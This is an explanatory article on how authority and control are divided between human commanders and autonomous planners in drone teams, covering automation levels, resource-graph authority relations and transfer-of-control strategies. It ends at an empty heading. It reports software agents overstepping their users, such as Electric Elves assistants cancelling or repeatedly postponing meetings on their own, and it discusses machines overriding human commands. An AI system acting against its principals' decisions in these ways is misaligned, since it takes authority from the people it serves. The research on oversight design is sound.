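# Authority allocation between human operators and autonomous planners in human-robot teams

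## The team, its members and the decisions they share

A human-robot team is a group of people and machines that carry out a mission together, such as a search for survivors after an earthquake. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine teaming as a partnership in which both sides pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. The people in the team are called operators, and each directs or supervises one or more robots. Many teams also include an autonomous planner, software that assigns tasks or routes to the robots and can revise them during the mission.

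Dividing authority in a team means settling who may steer a robot, who may change its plan, and whose decision prevails when one member asks for control and another has reason to refuse. Authority, which the next section defines formally, is the recognised standing to make such decisions. Having control means determining what the robot does at a given moment. A person holding the joystick has control, whether or not anyone gave them the authority.

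Chen and colleagues treat autonomy as a higher grade of automation, marked by self-determination and operation without human intervention. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, start from a relational definition, in which a subject X is autonomous with respect to another party Z about a goal G. This definition suits teams better because a robot can be free of one person's direction on one matter but bound by another's on a different matter. For example, a drone might choose its own path without consulting anyone but be unable to choose its destination.

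### Two drone teams in one disaster area

The following sections use an example from Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023), *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*. Two teams fly drones over the same disaster area to locate casualties or resources. The larger team has two drones, two bronze commanders, one silver commander and a planning agent, which is the team's autonomous planner. The smaller team has one drone, one bronze commander, one silver commander and its own planning agent. Because the drones share airspace, both teams expect them to report their availability and routes to each other and to negotiate over this information.

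Emergency services commonly divide command into gold (strategic), silver (tactical) and bronze (operational) levels. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave out gold because the decisions they study arise at the lower levels.

A bronze commander watches the video from one drone. They can change the drone's route, or take manual control to look at a target more closely or drop off medical supplies. The silver commander works at a base station, creates the tasks, and orders the drones to launch and land. For each drone, the silver commander draws a path by hand or has the planning agent generate one, which they can then modify. If the silver commander notices something in the video, they flag it for a bronze commander to examine.

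The planning agent runs on a server at the base station. It estimates how long each drone would need to reach a target and allocates a drone according to the fuel available. It selects a suitable set of drones if a task needs several. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also model the surroundings as an "environment agent", which holds facts such as wind strength, rain and ground visibility for the other agents to query. The drones stay on the ground in bad conditions. The two teams have eleven agents in total, including the environment agent.

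These teams exist only as a formal model, and Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave trials with real drones and users to future work. But the division of duties has a practical origin. In *HAC-ER*, Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2015) describe a working prototype of a disaster-response system that they designed with emergency responders and tried out with over 100 users. The journal account, *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (2016), mentions design workshops, laboratory studies and field trials with both experts and volunteers. The ordinary duties in the example are therefore reasonably close to what responders asked for, but the rules for settling disputes between team members have not been put to responders and users in the same way.

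### Mission, plan and movement

"Controlling a drone" may mean deciding what the mission is, what the plan is, or how the drone moves now.

The mission is what the team is trying to achieve. In the organisations that Ramchurn and colleagues worked with, gold sets the main objectives and silver turns them into tasks. Their prototype offers point tasks, in which a drone goes to a particular place, and region tasks, in which drones divide an area between them and sweep it.

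The plan assigns drones to tasks and sets their paths. In the prototype, each drone has its own software agent, and the agents work out the allocation using an algorithm called max-sum. Agents and tasks form the nodes of a graph, which the algorithm first prunes until it has no loops. The nodes then exchange messages about how useful each possible allocation would be, given flying time, priority and urgency. Each agent picks the allocation with the highest total across the messages it has received.

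The silver commander may dislike the result. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a drone that max-sum sends from east to west when the operators would rather it approach from the south, to get pictures of the ground along that path. The commander can add waypoints to change the path or assign a drone to a different task. If the commander assigns drone *i* to task *j*, the software deletes every link between that drone and the other tasks, so its set of available tasks becomes *D<sub>i</sub>* = {*j*}. Max-sum then reworks the allocation for the remaining drones around this constraint.

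Movement is the drone's current direction, speed and altitude. In the prototype, a bronze commander who takes over a drone steers it with a simulated joystick on a tablet and sets its altitude with a slider. The silver commander's screen then marks that drone as "tele-operated".

A bronze operator who moves or grounds a drone can disrupt the plan without meaning to. Ramchurn and colleagues note that the operator may ground a drone because the weather looks unsuitable, or steer it somewhere to gather imagery, and so disrupt what the silver commander had decided. The operator may not even have looked at the plan. Permission to steer therefore gives the operator some power over the plan, regardless of the formal hierarchy. The overlap is wider in Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's version, where bronze commanders may change routes outright, so a single drone's route can come from the planning agent,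 the silver commander or the bronze commander.

### Levels of automation

The oldest way to describe how people and machines divide such decisions is a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that runs from fully manual operation to a computer that acts without regard to the human. The planning agent sits low on this scale if it only draws a path when the silver commander asks for one, and high if it dispatches the drone and reports afterwards.

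*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale of automation levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. A drone that flies itself to a target while a bronze commander interprets the video has a high level for action and a low one for analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the levels chosen carefully because automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

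Researchers still build on these scales. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, September 2026) presents a version of an eight-level NASA scale in which every level has a name. The table applies it to a commander who wants a drone to investigate a target.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The commander does everything without help from software. |
| 2 | Operated | The commander steers remotely and uses software as a tool. |
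| 3 | Informed | The commander creates and assigns the task, and the drone executes it under strict supervision. |
| 4 | Task delegation | The software proposes tasks and the commander selects one. If the commander selects nothing in time, the software proceeds with its own proposal. |
| 5 | Play delegation | The software picks a ready-made procedure (a "play") that fits the commander's goals and constraints. The commander has a limited time to veto it. |
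| 6 | Goal delegation | The commander sets goals. The software starts the best task and reports it, and the commander can intervene only after the start. |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | The commander sets the mission goal, receives information only if the context requires it, and can override only after the start. |
| 8 | Mission delegation | The commander sets the mission goal and can neither follow nor influence what happens next. |

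### Adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative

A robot with adjustable autonomy can operate at several levels and switch between them during a mission as circumstances change. The bronze commander who stops watching video and takes the joystick lowers the drone's autonomy, and raises it again by letting go. Some authors use the term only when the operator picks the robot's mode, and call it adaptive autonomy when the robot does. A drone that leaves its route to avoid an intruder without waiting for an order is adaptive in this sense. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux* (roughly, "first steps towards adaptive autonomy without levels"), credit this distinction to Goodrich and colleagues. Many papers, though, treat the two terms as synonyms.

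In a mixed-initiative team, either the human or the machine can start a change. Mercier and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that compared two arrangements on a simulated space-assembly task. In one, the operator helped only when the machine asked; in the other, the operator could also step in at any time. Planning in the drone team follows the second arrangement. The silver commander sets a task, the planning agent proposes a path, the commander edits it, and the agent can recompute it.

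Some evidence suggests that the back-and-forth is worthwhile. Ramchurn and colleagues report pilot studies in which responders on the ground were more likely to accept a computed plan if silver commanders had first analysed, modified and validated it. Those plans told people where to go, and drones don't need to be persuaded, so the finding applies more to the bronze commanders than to their aircraft.

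### The objection to fixed levels

The main objection to fixed levels is that each one combines many separate permissions. A level specifies who generates the options, who chooses, whether the choice needs approval, what the operator is told, and whether the operator can still stop the action. Moving up one level may change several of these at once. A commander might want a drone to avoid other aircraft on its own but never to choose a landing site, and no single level allows that combination.

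Mercier and colleagues object that engineers define the autonomy levels in advance, that each level fixes which tasks belong to whom, and that the number of levels is limited. A mission will produce situations that fit none of them. In their French paper, they also doubt the ordering of the levels. If a robot can analyse and decide at a "high" level but a fault has knocked out one of its basic functions, it needs the operator just as much as a robot with a lower rating does.

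The drone team shows the problem even in normal operation. A silver commander who assigns a task by hand works at about level 3, and a bronze commander using the joystick works at level 2. A drone that avoids an intruder by itself is closer to level 6. All three can happen within the same minute, and averaging their levels would not accurately describe any of them.

Splitting the scale by function, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, removes part of the difficulty. Van Tuijn and colleagues reached a similar position when designing interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed boats. Two naval experts tried a level 4 design and a level 6 design and had no clear preference for either across all situations. The researchers then combined the two, so that the software gathers and interprets information at level 6 but safety-critical actions require human approval. Two more experts assessed the combined design,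 and the evaluations favoured different levels for different steps. Only four experts took part, and van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators of a mixed design may lose track of who is in control.

Experiments on levels of automation also suggest that which part of the task is automated matters more than the total amount of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, automating the selection of options lowered operators' workload and improved their situation awareness, but performance rose only slightly. When human and computer generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. A scale that places joint work midway between manual and automatic would not predict this result. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on operators of complex systems, accept that such models may not describe how these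 operators behave, and that predictions often disagree with real-life observations.

Levels also tend to rest on the assumption that the human is reliable. Mercier and colleagues found that in most of the studies they reviewed, the machine accepted the operator's inputs without evaluation. The operator is expected to step in when the robot fails, but is hardly ever considered a possible source of failure. Yet a commander may be tired, slow to react, or responsible for too many drones. Van Tuijn and colleagues class Level 4 in the table as keeping the human "in the loop", but at that level the software goes ahead if the commander does nothing before the time runs out. Doing nothing could mean that the commander has considered the proposal and is content to let it run, or that the commander has not seen it.

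One alternative to levels is to write out each permission, such as requiring the robot to consult the operator about the landing site in a medical emergency. Mercier and colleagues object that this takes a great many rules, which may conflict. They propose having the machine keep a plan of who is using which resource and revise it when someone intervenes. In their example, a ground robot meets an obstacle and starts to go round it. The operator, whose camera has a longer view, takes over the driving to pass on the other side. The robot's software checks the new heading for danger, finds none, and records the driving in its plan as the operator's task. If the radio link fails, the robot can take over again from the updated plan. Experiments on this design were still to come in 2008, so it illustrates an arrangement without levels but does not show that one works better.

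Levels remain a convenient vocabulary for designers and commanders discussing a system, but they describe how work is divided without specifying who may change the division. Suppose a bronze commander asks for manual control while the drone is avoiding another aircraft, one of several situations that Abeywickrama and Ramchurn treat as dilemmas about control. The team cannot decide whether to give the commander the joystick just by knowing that the drone was at level 6 a second ago. It also has to know who holds authority over the drone, who may ask for it and who may refuse. The rule for deciding this has to be ready before the drones take off, so someone also needs a way to check whether it will work in every situation the team can get into.

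## What it means to hold authority over a robot or a task

To have authority over a robot or a task, an agent (a person or a piece of software) needs the rest of the team to recognise its right to decide, and its decisions must prevail over those of other agents. Without that recognition, the team can ignore the agent's orders, and if the orders never prevail, the agent is only giving advice.

People easily confuse authority with four other things:

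- Capability: the agent has the skill and equipment to do something.
- Permission: the team's rules allow the agent to do it.
- Control: the agent actually determines what the robot does at that moment.
- Responsibility: the agent has to answer for what happens.

A single incident can separate all five. Suppose a drone is hovering near a damaged school, and the silver commander has the right to decide whether it flies down to the roof. A bronze commander who disagrees has to give way. But the silver commander has never learned to fly a drone, and the emergency service lets only trained pilots use the joystick. The bronze commander is a trained pilot and has to answer for any collision, but has put the tablet down to take a call. A volunteer who flies drones as a hobby picks it up and starts steering.

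| | Authority over the descent | Capability to steer | Permission to steer | Control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver commander | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Bronze commander | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Volunteer | no | yes | no | yes | no |

No two columns are the same. The silver commander can forbid the descent but is not allowed to fly it. The bronze commander is allowed to steer but cannot insist on the descent, and still has to answer for a collision. The volunteer has only the joystick and the skill to use it.

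Control does depend partly on capability. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence over a situation that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling agent prefers. This requires a minimum of ability, so the volunteer could not control the drone without knowing roughly how to fly it. It also requires a minimum of autonomy. If a strong wind cancels every movement of the joystick, the volunteer influences the flight but does not control it.

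Researchers do not always distinguish authority from control. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, write that an aircraft's crew take over the authority when they disconnect the autopilot, and that no agent has the authority when the autopilot disconnects itself without the crew noticing. In the terms used here, the crew had authority over the aircraft all along, and only control changed. Their formal definition is closer to this distinction because it covers both what each agent may do with something and which agent is using it now.

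### A mission as a graph of resources

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, explain that Mercier and colleagues work with authority instead of autonomy because they wanted to describe people and machines in the same way. Autonomy concerns only the machine, but either side can hold authority and either can make mistakes.

The method starts from the mission plan and treats anything the plan depends on as a resource. A resource can be physical, such as a sensor or an energy supply, or symbolic, such as a piece of information, a task, a goal, a constraint or an operator's input. The resources are the nodes of a graph, and an arrow from A to B means that A needs B.

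The robot's software builds this graph from the output of an automated planner. Mercier and colleagues mention JSHOP2, a planner that breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions the robot can carry out. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects. The software finds the dependencies by matching the effects of some actions to the preconditions of others. When the plan changes during the mission, the software updates the graph.

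In their example, a ground robot's goal is to reach a waypoint. This requires a navigation task, which requires energy, the robot's position, the steering wheel and a safe distance from obstacles. If an unexpected event removes one of these, everything that depends on it is affected.

A similar graph for the drone, with the goal of photographing the school roof, might have these arrows:

- The photographs need the route and the camera.
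- The route needs the flight controls and the battery.
- The flight controls need the battery.
- The camera needs the battery.

"The route" here means the task of flying a particular path. Everything depends on the battery, directly or indirectly. If the camera fails, the drone can still fly the route, but flying it no longer achieves the goal.

Some resources are shareable, such as the battery, which can power the motors and the camera at the same time. The flight controls are non-shareable because the drone cannot follow the joystick and a planned path at once. The camera is partly shareable, since several commanders can watch the video but only one can aim the lens. A designer would split it into two nodes, one for the video and one for the aim. Mercier and colleagues' approach requires objects of authority to be fine-grained enough for the software to detect and resolve conflicts over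 them.

### Authority as a relation between two agents

Tessier and Dehais define authority as a relation between two agents and a resource. Agent X has authority over resource R with respect to agent Y if X can control R "to the detriment of Y". The relation involves three rights:

- Access: X can use R to achieve a goal.
- Pre-emptability: X can use R as soon as it needs to, taking it from Y if necessary.
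- Control guarantee: once X controls R, Y cannot take it away.

Pre-emptability belongs to the agent who can take control, although the name suggests it belongs to the agent being interrupted. For example, a bronze commander with pre-emptability over the flight controls can interrupt the drone's software without waiting for it to finish.

Authority is relative, so the bronze commander might be able to pre-empt the drone's software but not the silver commander. Each pair of agents has its own authority relation for each resource. If the planning agent, the drone's software and both commanders can all use the flight controls, the team must settle six relations for that resource.

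The table shows the main states of the relation between the bronze commander and the drone's software over the flight controls.

| Bronze commander | Drone's software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptability | No access | The commander can take the controls at any time. The software may not use them, even when they are idle. |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The software can use the controls when they are free, but the commander can take them at any time. |
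| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take the controls from the other at any time, so neither has a guarantee. |
| Access | Access | Each has to wait for the other to let go, so both have a guarantee. |

Reversing the roles in the first two rows gives two more states, for a total of six. Tessier and Dehais call the state in which both agents have access "cooperation" and the state in which both have pre-emptability "competition". They warn that competing agents could keep taking the resource from each other indefinitely, which is inefficient or even dangerous.

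Mercier and colleagues model the six states as a Petri net, a diagram in which a token moves between places as events occur. Each event raises or lowers one agent's authority. In one of their examples, a ground robot has access to its steering wheel and the operator has pre-emptability. When the operator drives too close to an obstacle, the robot's authority goes up a step, so that both can pre-empt and are briefly in competition. The operator's authority then goes down a step, so that only the robot can pre-empt. The robot keeps the higher authority over the steering wheel until the emergency is over.

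Mercier and colleagues rank the three rights from weakest to strongest as access, pre-emptability and the control guarantee. Their list of states doesn't quite fit this ranking, because in the cooperative state both agents have the guarantee but neither has pre-emptability. An agent with access has the guarantee exactly when the other agent cannot pre-empt it, so a designer who has settled access and pre-emptability for both agents has also settled the guarantee.

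### How the route constrains the flight controls

The definition covers one resource at a time, but the arrows in the graph connect the relations for different resources. Suppose the team tries to protect the silver commander's route by giving the silver commander a control guarantee over it with respect to the bronze commander. The route depends on the flight controls. If the bronze commander can pre-empt those controls, they can pull the drone off the route without editing it, so the guarantee does not protect the route.

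More generally, if A needs B and B is non-shareable, then X has an effective guarantee over A only if Y cannot take B away from the task that serves A. Protecting a goal therefore requires protecting everything it needs, directly or indirectly. Shareable resources can also cause trouble, because someone allowed to run the camera without limit can drain the battery and end the flight.

The constraint applies in only one direction, so the bronze commander can have full authority over the flight controls without any authority over the route. This explains the problem Ramchurn and colleagues noticed in their prototype, where a bronze operator could disrupt the silver commander's plan just by steering.

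The team could resolve this conflict in several ways. It could stop the bronze commander from taking the joystick while the drone is on its route, but then nobody could inspect a target more closely. It could accept that the silver commander's authority over the route is weaker than it appears. Or it could let the bronze commander steer only within, say, 20 metres of the route, and record that limit as a constraint in the graph. "Authority over the drone" is shorthand for a set of such arrangements.

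### Able, free and allowed to act

*Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control* (Zieba, Polet and colleagues, 2009) starts from what a single agent needs to act alone, and distinguishes a robot's skill, capacity and authorisation. Skill means that the necessary technology and algorithms exist. Capacity depends on the mission's context and can change, so a robot may have the skill for a task and still be unable to do it. Authorisation, which the paper also calls prescription, determines whether the robot is allowed to perform a task or make a decision.

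Zieba and colleagues apply the concepts of skill, capacity and authorisation to carrying out a task, deciding how to carry it out, and identifying and managing the constraints on the goal. A drone might have all three for flying a route but lack the authorisation to choose that route.

*Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* requires an agent to be able to act (competence), free to act (availability) and allowed to act (prescription). It applies these conditions to a car driver and an automated speed control system. Competence corresponds roughly to capability in the list at the start of this section, and prescription to permission, while availability is an addition to that list. The three conditions do not include authority in the sense of whose decision prevails.

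The third condition has since changed. *Heuristic-based method for conflict discovery of shared control* (Vanderhaegen, 2021) uses "possibility to act" instead of prescription when analysing lane-keeping and cruise-control systems. *Educable learning-oriented multilevel shared autonomy for inclusive mobility and healthcare* (Vanderhaegen and Ascone, 2024) also lists possibility to act among the grounds for allocating tasks, alongside availability and competence. The two terms differ in ordinary usage. A driver whose brake pedal has jammed is allowed to brake but cannot.

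The competence, availability and prescription model covers a case that the resource account misses. The bronze commander might be able to pre-empt the drone's software but be busy giving first-aid instructions over the phone. Under the resource account, their authority over the flight controls is the same as when they were free, so the team can't tell from it that handing them the drone now would be a mistake. The competence, availability and prescription model includes the fact that the commander is unavailable. It would also identify a lack of competence in a commander who was free but had never flown in strong wind.

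The three rights do not depend on the operator's state, even though the graph can represent it. In one experiment, Mercier and colleagues made the operator's awareness of the situation a goal in the robot's graph. A defender of the resource account could similarly add the commander's attention as another resource.

In the reverse case, two qualified agents disagree. The bronze commander wants to steer the drone closer to the roof, while the planning agent wants to send it to another casualty. Both are able, free and allowed to direct the drone. Under the competence, availability and prescription model, neither has priority, but under the resource account, one does if it can pre-empt the other. A designer could add a priority to the prescription, such as "allowed unless the bronze commander objects", but that would introduce relative authority into the model.

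### A commander with authority but no radio link

Suppose the bronze commander is steering the drone towards the roof when the radio link fails. Nobody has withdrawn the commander's authority, but the joystick no longer has any effect.

Whether the commander still has authority under the formal definition depends on how one reads it. Mercier and colleagues call access a right but define it as a "capacity", and Tessier and Dehais write that X "can" control the resource. If these words mean physical ability, the commander loses authority when the link fails and regains it when the link returns, perhaps several times a minute on a poor connection. If they mean entitlement, the commander keeps authority throughout. Entitlement is the more useful reading because it establishes in advance that the commander may take back the controls once the link works again.

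The resource graph can represent the loss of the link if the link is one of its nodes. Manual steering needs both the link and the flight controls. Without the link, that task fails and the flight controls become idle. If the drone's software has access to the controls, it can start flying without pre-empting anyone, and the authority relation does not change. If the software has no access, it may not use the idle controls, and no one is both able and entitled to fly the drone.

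A team that wants only humans to steer must therefore agree before take-off on a rule that gives the software access when the link fails. Mercier and colleagues include broken communication among the reasons for a machine to take over an operator's task, and note that the mission plan can provide for changes of authority in advance.

The other model's result depends on its wording. For Zieba and colleagues, the commander would lack capacity, because capacity depends on the circumstances. With the terms competence, availability and prescription, the result depends on what "available" means. If it only means "not busy", the commander passes all three tests despite being unable to move the drone. Replacing prescription with possibility to act would catch the failure, but the model would no longer record separately that the commander is allowed to steer. The case suggests that a team should track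 both permission and ability to act.

With the model, we can also ask whether the drone's software is competent to do what the commander was doing. The software may be able to hover or fly the drone home but unable to tell whether a shape on the roof is a person. In that case, it should take over the flying but leave the search to someone else.

The commander may still have some control through instructions given earlier. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish direct control, which an agent exercises in the present, from indirect control, which works through arrangements made in advance. A commander who programmed the drone to return to base after 30 seconds without a signal has indirect control over what it does next. Flemisch and colleagues caution that indirect control weakens as time passes and the situation grows more complex, until most people would no longer call it control. For example,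 a commander who gave an instruction an hour ago would not have known about a helicopter that arrived later.

The team could transfer the drone to the silver commander if the commander's link still works, but neither model includes a rule for who may approve the transfer. Mercier and colleagues call the criteria that justify giving an agent more or less authority over a resource "meta-authority", and leave them to future experiments.

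## Requests to take or hand over control

A control request is a message in which one agent asks to take control from another or hand control to it. For example, if the bronze commander loses the radio link, the drone's software could ask the silver commander to steer. The team must know six things to act on the request without further discussion.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asks | The drone's software |
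| For what | The silver commander should take the flight controls but not the camera |
| For how long | Until the bronze commander's link returns |
| Who may answer | The silver commander |
| By when | Within 20 seconds |
| What happens if nobody answers | The drone hovers for two minutes, then lands on the nearest clear ground |

Teams need to agree when a transfer of control ends and who may answer a request for one. Without an agreed end, both commanders may think they are flying the drone once the bronze commander's link returns. If nobody has settled who may answer, the person at the controls may agree to a request they have no authority to grant. For example, a bronze commander can let go of the joystick but may not have the authority to lend the drone to the other team.

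The deadline can be no longer than the drone's situation allows, but it must give the person answering enough time to understand that situation. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, cites driving research in which drivers slowed down too little for a curve unless they had scanned it some 5 to 8 seconds before approaching it. With a three-second deadline, the silver commander might answer, but probably without understanding the situation.

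*World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) proposes that logistics equipment should halt, escalate and await clearance when neither the equipment nor the system coordinating it has a reliable picture of the situation. Equipment on the ground can stand still for hours, but a drone that halts in the air keeps draining its battery, so its fallback needs a second step, such as landing.

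### Asking, offering and seizing

An agent that seizes control doesn't wait for an answer, while one that asks for control leaves the decision to someone else. Whoever is flying the drone continues until the request is answered. An agent that offers control must also keep flying until somebody accepts, or nobody will be in control of the drone.

An agent whose authority includes pre-emptability may seize control, but one with only access must ask for it or wait. Seizing control is sometimes the right choice, for example when a commander sees a power line ahead and has no time to send a request.

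The faster an agent can take control, the easier it is to do so by accident. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines a driving mode in which the driver gets full control by applying torque to the steering wheel. One driver quoted in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) explained that a driver who flinches and grabs the wheel has taken control without wanting it, and another said that barely tapping the brake pedal is enough to take over. Requiring a second action to confirm would prevent some accidental takeovers but would also slow down drivers who need to intervene.

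The same drivers described cars that hand control back at a difficult moment, when a driver relying on the automation may not be watching the road. A car that stops steering whether or not the driver is ready hasn't offered control, because the driver had no chance to decline.

Control can also transfer without a message. In the logistics design, the coordinating system passes decisions to the local equipment when the equipment gets close enough, when its sensor readings differ too much from the system's model of the situation, or when that model is too old. These triggers save time, but everyone involved has to know them.

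### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002, that a fixed deadline with a fixed fallback worked badly in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one researcher and had to judge, for example, whether that person would get to a meeting on time. An early version learned when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

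The developers added a five-minute limit, after which a Friday agent decided by itself. One Friday agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision. A step can hand the decision to someone, take it back, or allow more time for it by changing arrangements with the rest of the team. For example, Friday could ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, and decide by itself if there is still no reply.

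To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each one, which is its average value over everything that might happen. Suppose the software asks a person, waits until time *T* and then decides by itself. The expected utility is

EU = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *P*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>person</sub>(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + Pr(no reply by *T*) × [*Q*<sub>software</sub>(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q* is the expected quality of a decision, and *W*(*t*) is the total loss from waiting until *t*. The integral covers cases where the person replies in time, and the last term covers the rest.

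Here is an example with made-up numbers. The drone's camera picks up a shape on a roof, and someone has to decide whether it is a casualty. The bronze commander's decision is worth 20 units and the software's is worth 12. At the end of each minute, there is a 50% chance that the commander replies. Waiting subtracts a total of 1 unit after one minute, 3 after two, 8 after three and 20 after four.

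If the software waits for up to two minutes, the expected utility is 0.5 × (20 − 1) + 0.25 × (20 − 3) + 0.25 × (12 − 3) = 16. The other strategies have the following expected utilities.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Software decides at once | 12 |
| Ask, wait up to 1 minute, take the decision back | 15 |
| Ask, wait up to 2 minutes, take the decision back | 16 |
| Ask, wait up to 3 minutes, take the decision back | 15.75 |
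| Ask, wait up to 4 minutes, take the decision back | 14.75 |
| Ask, wait up to 2 minutes, buy time, wait up to 2 more, take the decision back | 16.75 |

Each extra minute brings a 50% chance of gaining 8 units, an average gain of 4. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the second minute, which loses only 2 units, but not for the third, which loses 5.

In the last row, the silver commander gives the rescue crew another job to start on, which costs 1 unit and returns the waiting cost to its level two minutes earlier. The next two minutes of waiting then cost 1 and 2 units instead of 5 and 12. In this example, assigning the other job would be worthwhile if it cost less than 4 units.

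The best strategy changes if the commander is on the phone and has only a 10% chance of replying in each minute. Waiting a minute then gains 0.8 units on average but loses 1, so the software should decide at once.

Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this reasoning. The software should eventually take the decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, the calculation never changes, so software that was right to ask should keep waiting. Getting extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person who is very unlikely to reply won't use the time and one who is about to reply doesn't need it.

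They also show that no single strategy is best in every situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, their model gives a score of 14.8 if Friday decides alone, 41.9 if it asks and later takes the decision back, and −277 if it waits forever. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scores no better than deciding alone. In randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 members, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases.

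Friday chose between strategies while running by using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. An algorithm works out the best action for every situation. Users could also set their own rules, such as forbidding Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and the earlier disasters did not recur.

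Two simplifications in Friday's model matter for the drone team. The model assumes that users who reply are right, which is a safer assumption about people describing their own plans than about a commander looking at blurred video. It also treats each decision separately, but a commander who receives ten requests at once will answer most of them late.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this approach as a starting point for deciding when today's AI agents should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. The models would need to account for more factors, including whether an action can be undone and what the agent has permission to do.

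### Staying safe when a handover fails

A strategy that risks a crash can still have a high expected utility if the crash is unlikely enough. Zilberstein instead starts by asking whether the machine can stay safe if a person fails to respond.

Zilberstein calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach its goal. It is in a live state if it can still reach the goal, with help if necessary, and at a dead end if it can't. A Mars rover that stops, keeps its battery charged and waits for instructions is in a live state, while one that has run down its battery and can't recharge is at a dead end.

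Some semi-autonomous systems plan as if people did not exist. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may get stuck in a corner and have no representation of the owner who could free it. Others include human actions in their plans, along with uncertainty about when people will act. Zilberstein calls such a system strong if it always maintains a safe state, assuming that people cannot neglect it forever, and weak otherwise.

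Whether a system is strong therefore depends on what its designers assume about people. Suppose the drone offers control to the silver commander and hovers while it waits. If the commander always replies within two minutes and the battery lasts ten, hovering is safe. If the commander always replies eventually but with no time limit, the battery could run out first and the drone could crash, so a strong system would have to land while it still had enough charge.

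A realistic model of people also includes their mistakes, so Zilberstein suggests that a strong system might override human actions that lead to a dead end. This raises the separate issue of when a machine may refuse a command. For planning, Zilberstein proposes putting staying in a live state first and minimising cost second. The drone team would then reject any strategy that leaves too little battery for a landing, however well it scored on average, and could use expected utility to choose among the rest.

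### The Flip-Team model

Transfer-of-control strategies concern a single decision, such as whether to postpone a meeting. Steering a drone, however, involves a new decision every fraction of a second, and control may pass between the human and the machine several times. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model this as a game in which both minimise the same total cost. A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), applies the model to a simulated four-rotor drone.

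The model has two control modes, human and machine, and exactly one applies at each step. Each side then either does nothing or acts, which means trying to take control if the other side has it, or requesting a handover if it has control itself. Acting carries a penalty of *h* for the human and *a* for the machine, representing things like the effort of switching attention or the risk of the transition. A separate running penalty depends on how well the current controller performs, including its tracking error and energy use.

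The table gives the transition rules and the future costs. *V*<sub>H</sub> is the expected cost of the rest of the mission if the human controls the next step, and *V*<sub>A</sub> is the expected cost if the machine controls it.

| Human | Machine | If the human has control now | If the machine has control now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Human keeps it: *V*<sub>H</sub> | Machine keeps it: *V*<sub>A</sub> |
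| Does nothing | Acts | Human keeps it: *V*<sub>H</sub> + *a* | Machine keeps it: *V*<sub>A</sub> + *a* |
| Acts | Does nothing | Human keeps it: *V*<sub>H</sub> + *h* | Human gets it with probability *p*: *pV*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *p*)*V*<sub>A</sub> + *h* |
| Acts | Acts | Machine gets it: *V*<sub>A</sub> + *h* + *a* | Human gets it: *V*<sub>H</sub> + *h* + *a* |

Neither side can hand over control unless the other accepts it. Only the human can seize control, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the override probability. The human incurs a penalty *h* even if the attempt fails.

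The two future costs depend on later decisions, so Banik and Hovakimyan calculate them backwards from the end of the mission. At each step, the best pair of actions is the one with the lowest cost in the table.

### Working out the thresholds

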